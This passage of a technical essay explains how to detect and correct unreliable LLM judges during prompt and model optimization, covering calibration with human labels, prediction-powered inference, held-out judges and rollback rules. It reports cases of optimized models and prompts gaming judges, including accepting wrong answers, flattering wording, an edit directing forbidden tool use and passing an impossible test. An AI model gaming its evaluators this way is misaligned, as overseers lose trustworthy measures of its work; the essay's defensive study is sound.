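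Chen and colleagues also derive a ceiling on the AUC. They assume that a judge without a reference in effect works like a commit-first judge and accepts only answers that match its own. Let c be the share of questions it solves and k the number of possible answers. The judge then accepts correct answers at rate c. If its mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options, it accepts wrong answers at rate (1 − c)/(k − 1), which gives:

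AUC = ½ × [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)]

This exceeds 0.5 only if c is greater than 1/k, so the judge must solve more questions than it would by guessing. If the judge and the task model tend to make the same mistakes, the AUC will be lower. Sonnet solved 26.7% of the five-option research mathematics questions, which puts the ceiling at 0.54, and the measured AUC was 0.49. The formula covers only questions with a single right answer.

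Published accuracy can make c look too high. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, Sonnet correctly answered 84.0% of the questions it finished. Counting unfinished answers as failures lowered this to 62.6%, and on newer questions of similar difficulty its accuracy was 54.7%.

Chen and colleagues then used different gates to decide which edits to keep during the search. A gate can err by keeping an edit that makes the answers worse (a false accept) or discarding one that makes them better (a false reject).

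| Task | Gate | Within-question AUC | False accepts | False rejects | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Correct answers | – | 0 | 0 | 0.908 |
| | Judge that passed the screen | 0.735 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.825 |
| | Judge that failed it | 0.620 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.842 |
| | Random | – | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Mathematics | Correct answers | – | 0 | 0 | 0.363 |
| | Judge that failed the screen | 0.425 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.238 |
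| | Random | – | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.350 |

A judge passes if the confidence interval for its AUC lies entirely above 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The judge that failed on factual questions had an estimated AUC of 0.620, but its confidence interval was wide enough to include 0.5.

On mathematics, both runs with the judge gate ended below both runs with the random gate. The judge's AUC was below 0.5, so it tended to prefer wrong answers, which leads a search toward worse results.

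On factual questions, the judge that passed the screen kept no harmful edits, but it rejected so many useful ones that its final score was no better than the random gate's. Each gate had only two or three runs, and on mathematics even the gate with the correct answers barely beat the random one. Chen and colleagues claim only that the screen predicts the type of error, and they leave open whether a judge that passes would stay reliable through a long search. Wang's judges all started well above guessing, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.89, but by the end of training they accepted between 47% and 99% of the wrong answers.

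## Calibrating the judge against people during a run

Wang's judges stayed fixed during training while the answers they scored changed. Testing a judge before the search can't show how it will score new outputs like these, so the developer needs people to rate outputs during the search. Calibration here means measuring how a judge's scores differ from people's ratings and correcting the scores for that difference.

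### Measures of agreement

Suppose the shop's judge passes or fails each reply, and employees do the same for a sample of 100. Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of bad replies that it rejects, or 1 minus the false-positive rate. If the employees find 60 good replies, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 54 of them and rejects 32 of the 40 bad ones, so it agrees with the employees on 86 replies.

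Raw agreement can make a useless judge look good. If 90% of the replies are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The shop's judge passes 62% of the replies and the employees pass 60%, so they would agree on 0.62 × 0.60 + 0.38 × 0.40 = 52.4% by chance. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.524)/(1 − 0.524), or 0.71. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0. Youden's J, another summary, is sensitivity + specificity − 1, or 0.7 for the shop's judge. J is easier to compare between rounds because, unlike kappa, it doesn't change with the share of good replies when the judge's error rates stay the same.

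Developers often report the correlation between a judge's numerical scores and human scores, but correlation ignores constant differences. A judge that rates every reply two points higher than people do still correlates perfectly with them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those 36 also reached the paper's top tier on kappa.

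### Good correlation, poor choices

A correlation across many prompts can mislead in the same way as an AUC that compares answers to different questions. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 to score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47, but choosing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice.

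Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Within a single prompt, the correlation between scores and labels was only 0.27. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the search picks at random and gets an answer worth 0.74 on average.

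Rescaling the scores to fit the labels doesn't fix this. Across five judges, it raised the overall correlation by about 23% but barely changed the quality of the selected answers, because a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can't change which answer comes first. Comparing answers directly helped in some settings. On 7,000 pairs, it captured 61% of the possible improvement, against 21% for scoring them separately, but it did worse than separate scoring with four candidates and a strict budget.

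An easy test set can hide a judge's difficulty in telling similar answers apart. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating similar ones. The shop should therefore label replies from several competing prompts to the same question, and check how often the judge picks the reply that employees prefer. Landesberg studied single choices by a fixed judge, not repeated optimization, and the reference labels were only a proxy for quality.

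### Correcting a pass rate

If a developer knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra can recover the true share of good replies from the judge's pass rate. Let Q be that true share. Written with these two rates, the pass-rate formula from Zhou's experiment becomes:

pass rate = Q × sensitivity + (1 − Q) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for Q gives:

Q = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

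Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the measured error rates. In the shop's case, the judge's pass rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%, and the corrected rate is (0.62 − 0.2)/0.7 = 60%.

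The correction fails if the error rates change after the developer measures them. Suppose the search finds wording that gets more bad replies past the judge, and specificity falls to 0.5 while quality stays the same:

| | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good replies | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Judge's pass rate | 62% | 74% |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 60% | 77% |
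| Corrected with new error rates | 60% | 60% |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The old correction makes the false gain larger because it divides by the old J of 0.7, which turns a rise of 12 points into one of 17.

Calibrating the judge once may be enough when nothing is being optimized. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 labelled pairs, then used them to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The paper lists constant error rates as an assumption. That may roughly hold for a fixed collection, but a search keeps shifting the collection toward texts the judge scores highly.

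Even without a search, error rates can differ enough between two sets of answers to reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the answers of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49, so the wrong result looked certain. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

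The same thing can happen when comparing the starting prompt with the optimized prompt, so each prompt needs its own error rates. Similar values of J don't justify sharing error rates. On mathematics questions, the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead.

### A schedule for fresh labels

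The shop can build a schedule from the arithmetic above:

1. Before the search, employees label about 100 replies from the starting prompt.
2. Every three rounds, and whenever the judge's score jumps, the shop runs its current best prompts on fresh questions and employees label a sample of the replies.
3. The shop calculates sensitivity and specificity separately for each prompt.
4. If specificity has fallen, someone reads the bad replies that the judge passed. The shop then repairs the judge and rescores the leading prompts before the search continues.

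In this example, each 0.1 drop in specificity adds four points to the pass rate and almost six to the old corrected figure. A sample of 100 contains about 40 bad replies, which is enough to notice a fall in specificity from 0.8 to 0.5, or about three standard errors. A fall to 0.7 is only about one standard error and could easily be chance.

The three-round interval is a guess, since none of these studies compared intervals. In Zhou's training, two rounds were enough to inflate the judge's pass rate. An optimizer that reads the judge's comments may also need frequent checks. Checking one prompt at the start and after rounds 3, 6 and 9 takes 400 labels, which is a lot if the judge reads only 1,000 replies in the whole search. A small search might have room for only two checks, one halfway through and one at the end.

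A purely random sample spends many labels on ordinary replies. The shop can learn more about exploits by oversampling replies with very high scores, since these decide which prompt survives, and replies on which two judges disagree. It should still label some from every group, because judges can agree on an error. It also has to record each reply's chance of selection, so that it can undo the oversampling afterwards. Suppose it draws 150 of 1,000 replies like this:

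| Group | Replies | Labelled | Bad among those labelled | Weight | Estimated bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree | 100 | 40 | 20 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Very high score, no disagreement | 400 | 80 | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| All others | 500 | 30 | 9 | 16.7 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 69 | | 400 |

Each group's weight is the number of replies in it divided by the number labelled. Without weights, 46% of the replies would seem bad, but the weighted estimate is 40%. Oversampling widens the interval around the overall estimate to about ±9 points here, against ±8 for a random sample of 150, but it gives the shop 80 labels on the replies most likely to mislead the search.

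### Prediction-powered inference

Dividing by J makes the corrected pass rate imprecise when the judge is poor. Lee and colleagues compared this correction with simply averaging the human labels it uses. By their formula, if half of the outputs are good and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 for the correction to be more precise, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough.

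Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, avoids dividing by J. It starts from the judge's average on all outputs and subtracts the judge's average overstatement on a labelled sample:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all replies − (judge's pass rate − people's pass rate on the labelled replies)

Suppose the judge passes 74% of 1,000 replies. On 100 other replies from the same prompt, it passes 75% and the employees pass 61%. The judge overstates quality by 14 points, so subtracting 14 from 74 gives an estimated pass rate of 60%. This estimate draws on the judge's large sample and uses the employees' ratings to correct its average error.

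A tuned version, PPI++, relies on the judge only as far as its verdicts track the labels:

estimate = people's pass rate on the labelled replies + λ × (judge's pass rate on all replies − judge's pass rate on the labelled replies)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge's scores out of the estimate. In the example, the best λ is about 0.45, which gives 61 + 0.45 × (74 − 75), or about 60.5%.

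Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for these estimates. With the shop's numbers and 1,000 unlabelled replies, they imply roughly the following numbers of labels for a 95% interval:

| Method | ±10 points, specificity 0.8 | ±10 points, specificity 0.5 | ±5 points, specificity 0.8 | ±5 points, specificity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
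| Human labels alone | 93 | 93 | 369 | 369 |
| Error-rate correction | 114 | 688 | 1,417 | Impossible |
| PPI | 59 | 100 | 337 | 525 |
| PPI++ | 49 | 76 | 218 | 313 |

In the impossible case, the interval would be ±7 points even with unlimited labels, because 1,000 judge verdicts are too few at that specificity. PPI++ saves nearly half of the labels while the judge is good, but less than a fifth after the search has weakened it. These figures assume a random sample of independent replies. Several replies to the same question provide less information than the same number of independent replies. Oversampling requires a version of PPI that divides each labelled disagreement by that reply's chance of selection.

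On real data, the intervals can be wide even with the best method. Chen and colleagues used 414 to 494 human comparisons for each of three pairs of chatbots and treated only a tenth of them as labelled. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the error-rate correction. The difference between two versions is even harder to estimate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled outputs for each of two versions, and the corrected difference could still be anywhere from −15 to +20 points.

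The error-rate correction also needs enough bad outputs to measure specificity. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels of the rarer class for one film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

PPI can also be wrong when the labels are old. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested a related method that uses labels to convert judge scores into expected quality. About 51% of the test outputs were good, and when only 30% of the labelled sample was good, the estimate was 14 points too low. The error-rate correction stayed within a point because it only needs the judge's error rates to stay constant. Old labels can therefore bias PPI when a search actually improves the replies, and bias the error-rate correction when a search makes the judge less reliable. Fresh labels on the current prompt's outputs protect against both problems,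 but they can't make up for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at 15 points when the true lead was 5.

### Tuning the judge to match people

Developers can also use labels to find ways to improve the judge. Wahi spent six rounds trying to bring a judge's 1-to-5 code quality scores closer to reference scores for 54 codebases. The counts in the table are calculated from his percentages.

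| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to counter leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for subscriptions left open | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

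Four rounds of new instructions gained nothing. The sixth round changed only the output format, not the rubric, so that the judge wrote its reasons before its score. Wahi argues that because a language model writes in sequence, a judge that starts with a score then invents reasons for it. He concludes more broadly that the order of the output constrains a judge even when it ignores the rubric's advice.

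The result is promising, but it comes from single runs with one model family. The last change gained five codebases over round 5 and three over the original rubric. Reasoning first slightly lowered the accuracy of Kohli's nine-judge panel, but it is easy to test.

The reference scores are a bigger problem. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the codebases and settled their disagreements by consensus. A strong model scored the other 39, after being tuned until its scores came within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Most of the table therefore shows how well one model agrees with another. If both models are too lenient about the same faults, they will still agree, and the table won't reveal the error.

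This also makes it harder to explain why the judge's agreement was much higher on the subset used for tuning. Overfitting is a likely cause with so few examples, but only those 15 codebases had human scores, so part of the gap could come from the different source of labels. Human scores for some of the 39 would separate the two causes.

### Two stages at Dropbox

Dropbox has used human labels on a larger scale for Dash, its search and chat product. *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes a judge that rates from 1 to 5 how well a document matches a search. People rated the same documents and explained their ratings. GEPA then rewrote the judge's prompt for a cheaper model, using the size and direction of each disagreement and the explanations from both the person and the judge.

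In early experiments, the optimizer overfit by copying keywords, usernames and whole phrases from the examples into the prompt, which raised agreement on those examples but not on others. Some prompts also changed the rating scale to 1–3 or 1–4. The team added instructions that forbade both. For a stronger judge that several other systems depended on, the team restricted the search further. People explained the judge's large errors, the team condensed the explanations into one-line rules, and the optimizer could only choose which rules to include. One rule lowers the rating of documents more than a year old unless they are clearly still current.

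The optimized prompt for the cheaper model reduced the mean squared error against human ratings from 8.83 to 4.86 on a scale from 0 to 100. If 100 stands for the largest possible difference on every document, the typical gap fell from about 1.2 points to 0.9 on the rating scale. The team also counted unreadable verdicts as completely wrong, a rule that would have prevented the incident with Wahi's silent parser.

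For the chat assistant, Dropbox went on to use tuned judges as the target of a search. Jumani and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*, describe the two stages:

1. People rated internal chats on five criteria, such as whether the assistant understood the request and chose the right sources. They also noted the reasons and assigned codes to the failures. GEPA and MIPROv2 tuned the judges' prompts to match these ratings.
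2. GEPA then optimized the assistant's system prompt. It replayed past chats with each candidate prompt and used the judges' scores and reasoning to propose the next one.

After launch, incomplete answers fell by 26% and answers that missed a key part of the request by 13%. Answers also became 9.8% shorter on average, so the search had not simply exploited a preference for length. Jumani and Meyerzon report no overfitting to the judges in this second stage, but they don't say whether people or judges counted the incomplete answers. If the same judges counted them, some of the gain could be overfitting. They also report no new comparison between the judges and people after the search, when specificity could have fallen. Most edits to the assistant's prompt were small, and automated checks covered its structure and size, which probably limited the damage a flawed score could do.

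### When the labels are wrong

All these corrections treat people's ratings as the truth, although people disagree. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or have a way to settle disputes. Otherwise even a perfect judge looks flawed. Suppose 60% of the replies are good, and a single rater mislabels a random 10% of the good replies and 10% of the bad ones. Measured against those labels, a perfect judge appears to have a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.86. The correction then changes the judge's accurate estimate of 60% to 58%, the share of replies the rater labeled good.

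Judges and people also tend to disagree most on difficult cases. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, they differed most on answers that the people also disagreed about among themselves. The shop could have two employees label each reply and report their agreement with each other alongside the judge's agreement with them. If the employees reach a kappa of only 0.6, a judge with a kappa of 0.6 may be as good as another employee, and tuning it further could teach it one employee's habits.

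An employee's standards can also change. Someone who fails the first reply that promises "individual review" may accept such replies after seeing thirty more, or may become stricter after noticing a fault that the instructions never mentioned. The labels then show a change in quality that didn't happen. None of these studies measured such shifts during a search, but the shop can check for them by mixing some replies from the first batch into each later one, without marking them as old. If employees passed 60% of those replies the first time and now pass 68%, they have become more lenient. They can then agree on a written rule and relabel the affected replies.

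The rating form can also influence raters. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the form showed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls people towards that verdict. Raters should see neither the judge's score nor which prompt produced a reply. As a further precaution, nobody in the essay experiment rated two versions from the same chain.

Blind rating doesn't help when the same misleading feature raises both human ratings and the judge's scores. In the multilingual study, human annotators also chose the longer response more than half the time, and a new employee at the shop might pass a friendly offer of "individual review" for the same reason the judge does. The judge's specificity would then look excellent, and more labels from the same kind of rater would only narrow the confidence interval around a wrong estimate. For claims about the shop's procedures,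 a smaller set of labels from someone who checks each promise against the returns manual would be better.

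## Held-out judges and outside checks

People's ratings are the most direct check on a judge, but they are too slow to collect after every edit. For a faster check, a developer can hold back questions or a judge from the search. Held-out questions catch different faults than a held-out judge does.

### Fresh questions and a fresh judge

Testing on fresh questions can't reveal that a prompt exploits the same weakness in the judge on every input. If every reply promises an "individual review" and the judge passes 80% of them on the practice questions, it will pass about 80% on fresh questions too. Detecting the problem requires a different judge or a check that doesn't rely on a judge.

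Testing on fresh questions exposes lucky choices. Lumer and colleagues used GEPA to choose among seven candidate prompts by their scores on 24 validation tasks. The winner's reward rose by 0.202 on those tasks, but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. Nearly half of the winning prompt was a memorized answer key. The key added no reward, even on the training questions it covered, so the researchers attribute the gap between the two gains to choosing by a noisy judge on a small sample.

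Wahi protects his held-out cases by splitting the data once and keeping the split fixed. Code runs the starting prompt on every case, then divides the cases so that both parts have the same pass rate. The models that diagnose failures and write edits never see the held-out cases, and only the overall pass rate on those cases is recorded. With this procedure, gains were similar on the 81 training cases and the 19 held-out ones, which is evidence against memorization but doesn't show whether the gains came from flattering the judge.

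His system also warns when the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the held-out ones. This warning is less reliable with few held-out cases, because a good edit may not fix any of them. An edit that fixes one case in ten and breaks none has a 14% chance of fixing none of the 19 held-out cases, and a 53% chance of fixing none if there are only six. Wahi's other held-out sets have four to eight cases, and he uses them to flag possible problems.

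### The gap test

To test for judge overfitting, the shop runs the starting prompt and the optimized prompt on the same fresh questions and has both judges score the stored replies. Each judge's gain is its score for the optimized prompt minus its score for the starting prompt. Then:

gap = in-loop judge's gain − held-out judge's gain

Here is a case with 100 questions and pass-or-fail verdicts:

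| Judge | Starting prompt | Optimized prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-loop | 62% | 80% | +18 |
| Held-out | 58% | 61% | +3 |

The gap is 15 points. To find its margin of error, the shop calculates the same difference for each question. If the in-loop judge changed from fail to pass and the held-out judge didn't change, the difference is +1. Suppose it is +1 for 24 questions, −1 for 9 and 0 for 67. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation 0.56, so the standard error is 0.56/√100 = 0.056, and the 95% interval runs from 4 to 26 points.

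Working question by question matters because treating the four pass rates as independent samples would give an interval from −3 to 33 points, which includes zero, and the shop would miss the problem. If it has several replies per question, it can use the bootstrap, as Zhou does, by drawing whole questions at random with replacement, recalculating the gap, and repeating this 10,000 times.

Different results call for different readings:

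| In-loop judge | Held-out judge | Gap and interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% → 80% | 58% → 61% | 15 (4 to 26) | Probably overfitting |
| 62% → 80% | 42% → 59% | 1 (−10 to 12) | The held-out judge is stricter, with no sign of overfitting |
| 62% → 70% | 58% → 61% | 5 (−6 to 16) | Nothing, because the gap could be zero or large |

In the middle row, the judges end 21 points apart, but they started 20 points apart. Yang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to weight training. They had a second judge from another family grade the outputs every 20 steps. They point out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve but can't make one judge's curve rise while the other's falls.

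Judges can also disagree about which output is best even without any search. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether assistants offer help beyond the request, gave the same replies from 50 dialogues to three judges. GPT-5.4 ranked GPT-5.5 first, while the judges from Anthropic and Moonshot ranked Qwen3.5-397B first. Someone who looked only at final scores could mistake this disagreement for overfitting.

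Subtracting the starting scores removes only a constant difference, though. Suppose customers want warmth and the search makes replies warmer. If the held-out judge gives no credit for it, a gap will appear even though quality rose. A poor held-out judge also produces a gap. While a judge's error rates stay fixed, its pass rate changes by Youden's J times the change in the share of good replies. If that share rises by 20 points, the pass rate rises by 18 points for a search judge with a J of 0.9 and by 10 points for a held-out judge with a J of 0.5, which leaves a gap of 8 points without any overfitting.

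A fall in the held-out score is therefore more worrying than a smaller rise. In either case, someone should read the replies behind the gap, which in the example are the replies to 24 questions.

Chance can change scores more than one might expect. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, ran one unchanged program on the same 104 database tasks four times, and the pass rate ranged from 46% to 58%. When two judges score the same replies, this variation affects both judges' gains, so it partly cancels out in the gap between them. It doesn't cancel out in the held-out judge's gain, which the shop also wants to know.

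### A held-out judge that was fooled

The gap test fails when the held-out judge accepts the same wrong answers as the training judges. This happened when Zhou trained a Qwen model against a panel of three judges. The panel's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by 32 percentage points while accuracy stayed flat. The rate for the held-out judge, Qwen3-14B, rose by 29 points, from 56% to 85%.

About four-fifths of the answers were wrong, so passing more wrong answers would by itself raise the panel's pass rate by about 26 points and the held-out judge's by about 23. The gap between these increases is under three points, too small to distinguish from zero on the 128 test questions. Under the gap test, this would look like a large, genuine improvement even though the true gain was zero. A small gap is therefore not evidence of improvement, although a large one is evidence of overfitting.

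Qwen3-14B is related to the trained model, which may have made it a weaker check, but the way it judged probably mattered more. Like the panel, it read a finished answer and rated how correct it looked. On the answers from two of Zhou's Gemma runs, Qwen3-4B accepted more than 60% of the wrong ones when it rated them as shown, but only 0.5% and 1% when it had to solve each problem first. The weights and answers were the same, so the improvement came from the change in procedure. Changing the model family had not produced this improvement.

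Only the hidden exact-match check showed that accuracy was flat. Errors found by a prompt search may carry over from one judge to the other less well than those found by weight training, but a developer who has only the two judges' scores can't tell whether they have carried over.

### When the check itself is noisy

A poor check can also make judges look worse than they are. Suppose a reply deserves a 7 and all three of the shop's judges give it a 7, but a hurried employee gives it a 5. All three judges will then seem to share an error, overrating the reply by two points.

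Afrin and Shihab work out the size of this effect. If a judge's true error is e and the quality measure's error is n₁, the judge's apparent error is e − n₁. Every judge's apparent error contains the same n₁. If the judges' true errors are independent with a variance of 1, and n₁ also has a variance of 1, then each apparent error has a variance of 2 and any two have a covariance of 1, so their correlation is 0.5. By the panel formula, a panel of any size would then seem to be worth at most two independent judges, even though the judges' true errors are all independent. Disagreement within the panel does not reveal the mistake, because n₁ cancels when one judge's apparent error is subtracted from another's.

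A second quality measure, with its own independent error n₂, can separate the two. The shop calculates one judge's apparent error against the first measure and another judge's against the second:

covariance of (e₁ − n₁) and (e₂ − n₂) = covariance of e₁ and e₂

The noise drops out because n₁ and n₂ are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. In the example, the covariance falls from 1 to its true value of 0. If the judges did share an error, the covariance would stay positive. Using the same judge on both sides gives that judge's true error variance.

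In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the two-measure estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true variance of 0.625, however noisy the measures were. Suitable measures are harder to find in practice. When Afrin and Shihab used two reward models from different families, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics questions and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the models tended to disagree about which answer was better, so neither could safely be used as a measure of quality.

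The method also fails if a measure shares the judges' errors. If both measures overrate "individual review" as much as the judges do, all the apparent errors are zero and the problem goes undetected. Two held-out language models are therefore a weaker pair of measures than one held-out model and a set of exact answers.

### Which checks are most independent

The table runs roughly from the least independent check to the most.

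| Check | What it can still share with the in-loop judge |
|---|---|
| Same model, another prompt | Knowledge, mistaken beliefs and most tastes |
| Another model family | Common misconceptions and a weakness for plausible errors |
| Hidden tests or exact answers | The developer's idea of the task, including anything the tests leave out |
| People | A liking for fluent, friendly or long replies |

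The last two places are debatable. Persuasive wording can't affect a check against an exact answer, but such a check covers only questions such as the last day for a return. An employee can notice a fault that no test anticipated, but may be persuaded by the same wording that persuades the judge. The first row also depends on what the new prompt changes. Rewording the instructions does little, while Zhou's blind solving worked better than switching to a different model family.

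A held-out check can't reveal faults it shares with the optimization loop. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a held-out panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. The panel applied the same rubric as the training judge, so any gap between their scores came from the judge and couldn't show what the rubric omitted.

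*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) instead rescored the answers with two judges from different families that never saw the rubric. Its authors argue that the rubric score is bound to rise in training and so proves nothing. Adding the rubric to the training reward raised one answer-quality score from 0.743 to 0.755 and another from 0.637 to 0.648. These gains are small, but they are harder to attribute to the rubric's wording than a rising reward curve is. Both studies trained model weights.

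### Gaps in published prompt searches

Few prompt-optimization papers report enough data to calculate the gap between the in-loop judge's gain and another judge's gain. Elganayni and colleagues do, because they optimized legal prompts against each of two judges and scored the results with both. Each cell below shows this gap (in-loop minus other) in points out of 100.

| Task model | Qwen judge in the loop | DeepSeek judge in the loop |
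|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 − 7.17 = −1.72 | 3.40 − 2.31 = +1.09 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 − 3.92 = +2.59 | 4.72 − 3.21 = +1.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 − 3.50 = +0.70 | 2.79 − 1.00 = +1.79 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 − 12.06 = −5.32 | 5.97 − 5.77 = +0.20 |

The eight gaps average 0.1 points, so being the in-loop judge gave no general advantage. The published standard errors imply a margin of error of about two points on each gap. Only two gaps clearly exceed it, one positive and one negative. All four gaps with DeepSeek in the loop are positive. This fits Elganayni and colleagues' view that strict feedback ties prompts to the judge, but the effect is small, and each cell comes from a single search.

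*ConceptMix++* (2025) optimized prompts for image generators. When GPT-4o scored the results, prompts tuned with a small open model, InternVL3-8B, as judge did nearly as well as prompts tuned with GPT-4o. The paper takes this as strong evidence that the images really improved. It is good evidence that the gains don't just come from a quirk of GPT-4o, but it can't rule out a preference that both models share. The rescoring in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* compares two optimizers without comparing either to a starting prompt, so it gives no gap of this kind.

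These results are milder than Zhou's or Wahi's keyword case. Prompt searches may overfit less than weight training does, or searches that overfit badly may rarely be published with a second judge's scores.

### Every look uses up some independence

A held-out judge stops being held out once its scores influence the search. Suppose the shop has ten equally good prompts, checks each on 100 questions and keeps the one the held-out judge scores highest. With a pass rate near 60%, each score has a standard error of about 4.9 points. If the errors are independent, the winner's score will overestimate its true pass rate by about 7.5 points on average, compared with about 4 points if the shop picks from three prompts. Using the same questions for every prompt makes the errors more alike, which reduces the overestimate. Using more questions also reduces it, but the shop would still be selecting for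 the held-out judge's biases.

Chen and colleagues disclose that they used held-out tasks to choose which result to report. On each of two memory benchmarks, they took the three candidates with the highest training scores, tested them on the held-out tasks, and reported the best result. On one benchmark, the three scored 59.3%, 60.8% and 59.5%. The first had the highest training score, so choosing on the held-out tasks raised the reported score by 1.5 points. A fourth candidate had the highest held-out score, 63.0%, but its training score was outside the top three. They left it out of the headline result because including it would have meant changing their selection rule after seeing the held-out scores.

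A held-out judge can influence optimization indirectly, through its comments. When the auditing model in Wahi's system rejects an edit, the optimizer can revise it up to three times, and it keeps a record of the earlier objections. Wahi concedes that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better at satisfying the auditing model. A developer who adjusts a prompt after reading a held-out judge's comments is also revising it in response to the judge, though more slowly.

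The shop could run the held-out judge once halfway through the search and once at the end, and decide beforehand what result would make it act. The optimizer should not receive the held-out judge's comments or scores. The shop should use this judge only to reject the leading prompt, not to choose among several, because choosing by its score turns that score into a target. Using new questions for each check keeps the results from depending on the luck of one particular set. If the shop repairs its in-loop judge based on the held-out judge's results, it needs a different judge, or new labels from people, for the next final check.

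### Reject, roll back or stop

Wahi's acceptance rule decides what happens to each edit:

1. Fixed checks in code examine the edit. They limit the number of changes and added examples, look for instructions to open files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still produces the required format.
2. A language model then reviews whether the edit is general and makes sense.
3. If both approve, code applies the edit and runs the training cases again. The edit stays only if the pass rate is at least as high as before.

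A failure in the first step is final, even if the language model would have approved. The order also saves money. In his 100-case run, proposing and reviewing an edit took about 15,000 tokens, while running the cases took about 45 million.

Over roughly 50 rounds, Wahi logged 13 rejections and reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the model to use tools it should not use | 3 |
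| Too many added examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The model passed a test that no honest answer could pass | 1 |

The language model had approved all six edits that were reversed, so its approval can't be final. The two rejections for added examples are weaker evidence, because the optimizer's instructions allowed three examples per round while the code allowed one.

None of the 13 was a case of judge overfitting, and the rule isn't designed to catch it. If a judge decides the pass rate in step 3, an edit that exploits the judge's biases raises that rate, so the rule keeps it. The keyword preamble contained no forbidden instructions and kept the output format, so it could have passed every fixed check. The rule needs one more condition, based on a measure that doesn't depend on the in-loop judge.

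For the shop, that condition could start with questions about return dates. If an edit lowers the share of correct dates, code rejects it, however the judges score the replies. This check takes very little compute and can run every round, on dates the optimizer never sees.

The shop uses the held-out judge at the two planned looks. If the gap is clearly positive and the held-out score hasn't risen, the shop should roll back to the last prompt that passed a check and have an employee read the disputed replies before the search resumes. Deleting the newest line may not be enough, because later edits may have built on it. If the held-out score is flat and the gap is still uncertain, stopping is sensible, because more rounds would add optimization pressure with no sign of a benefit.

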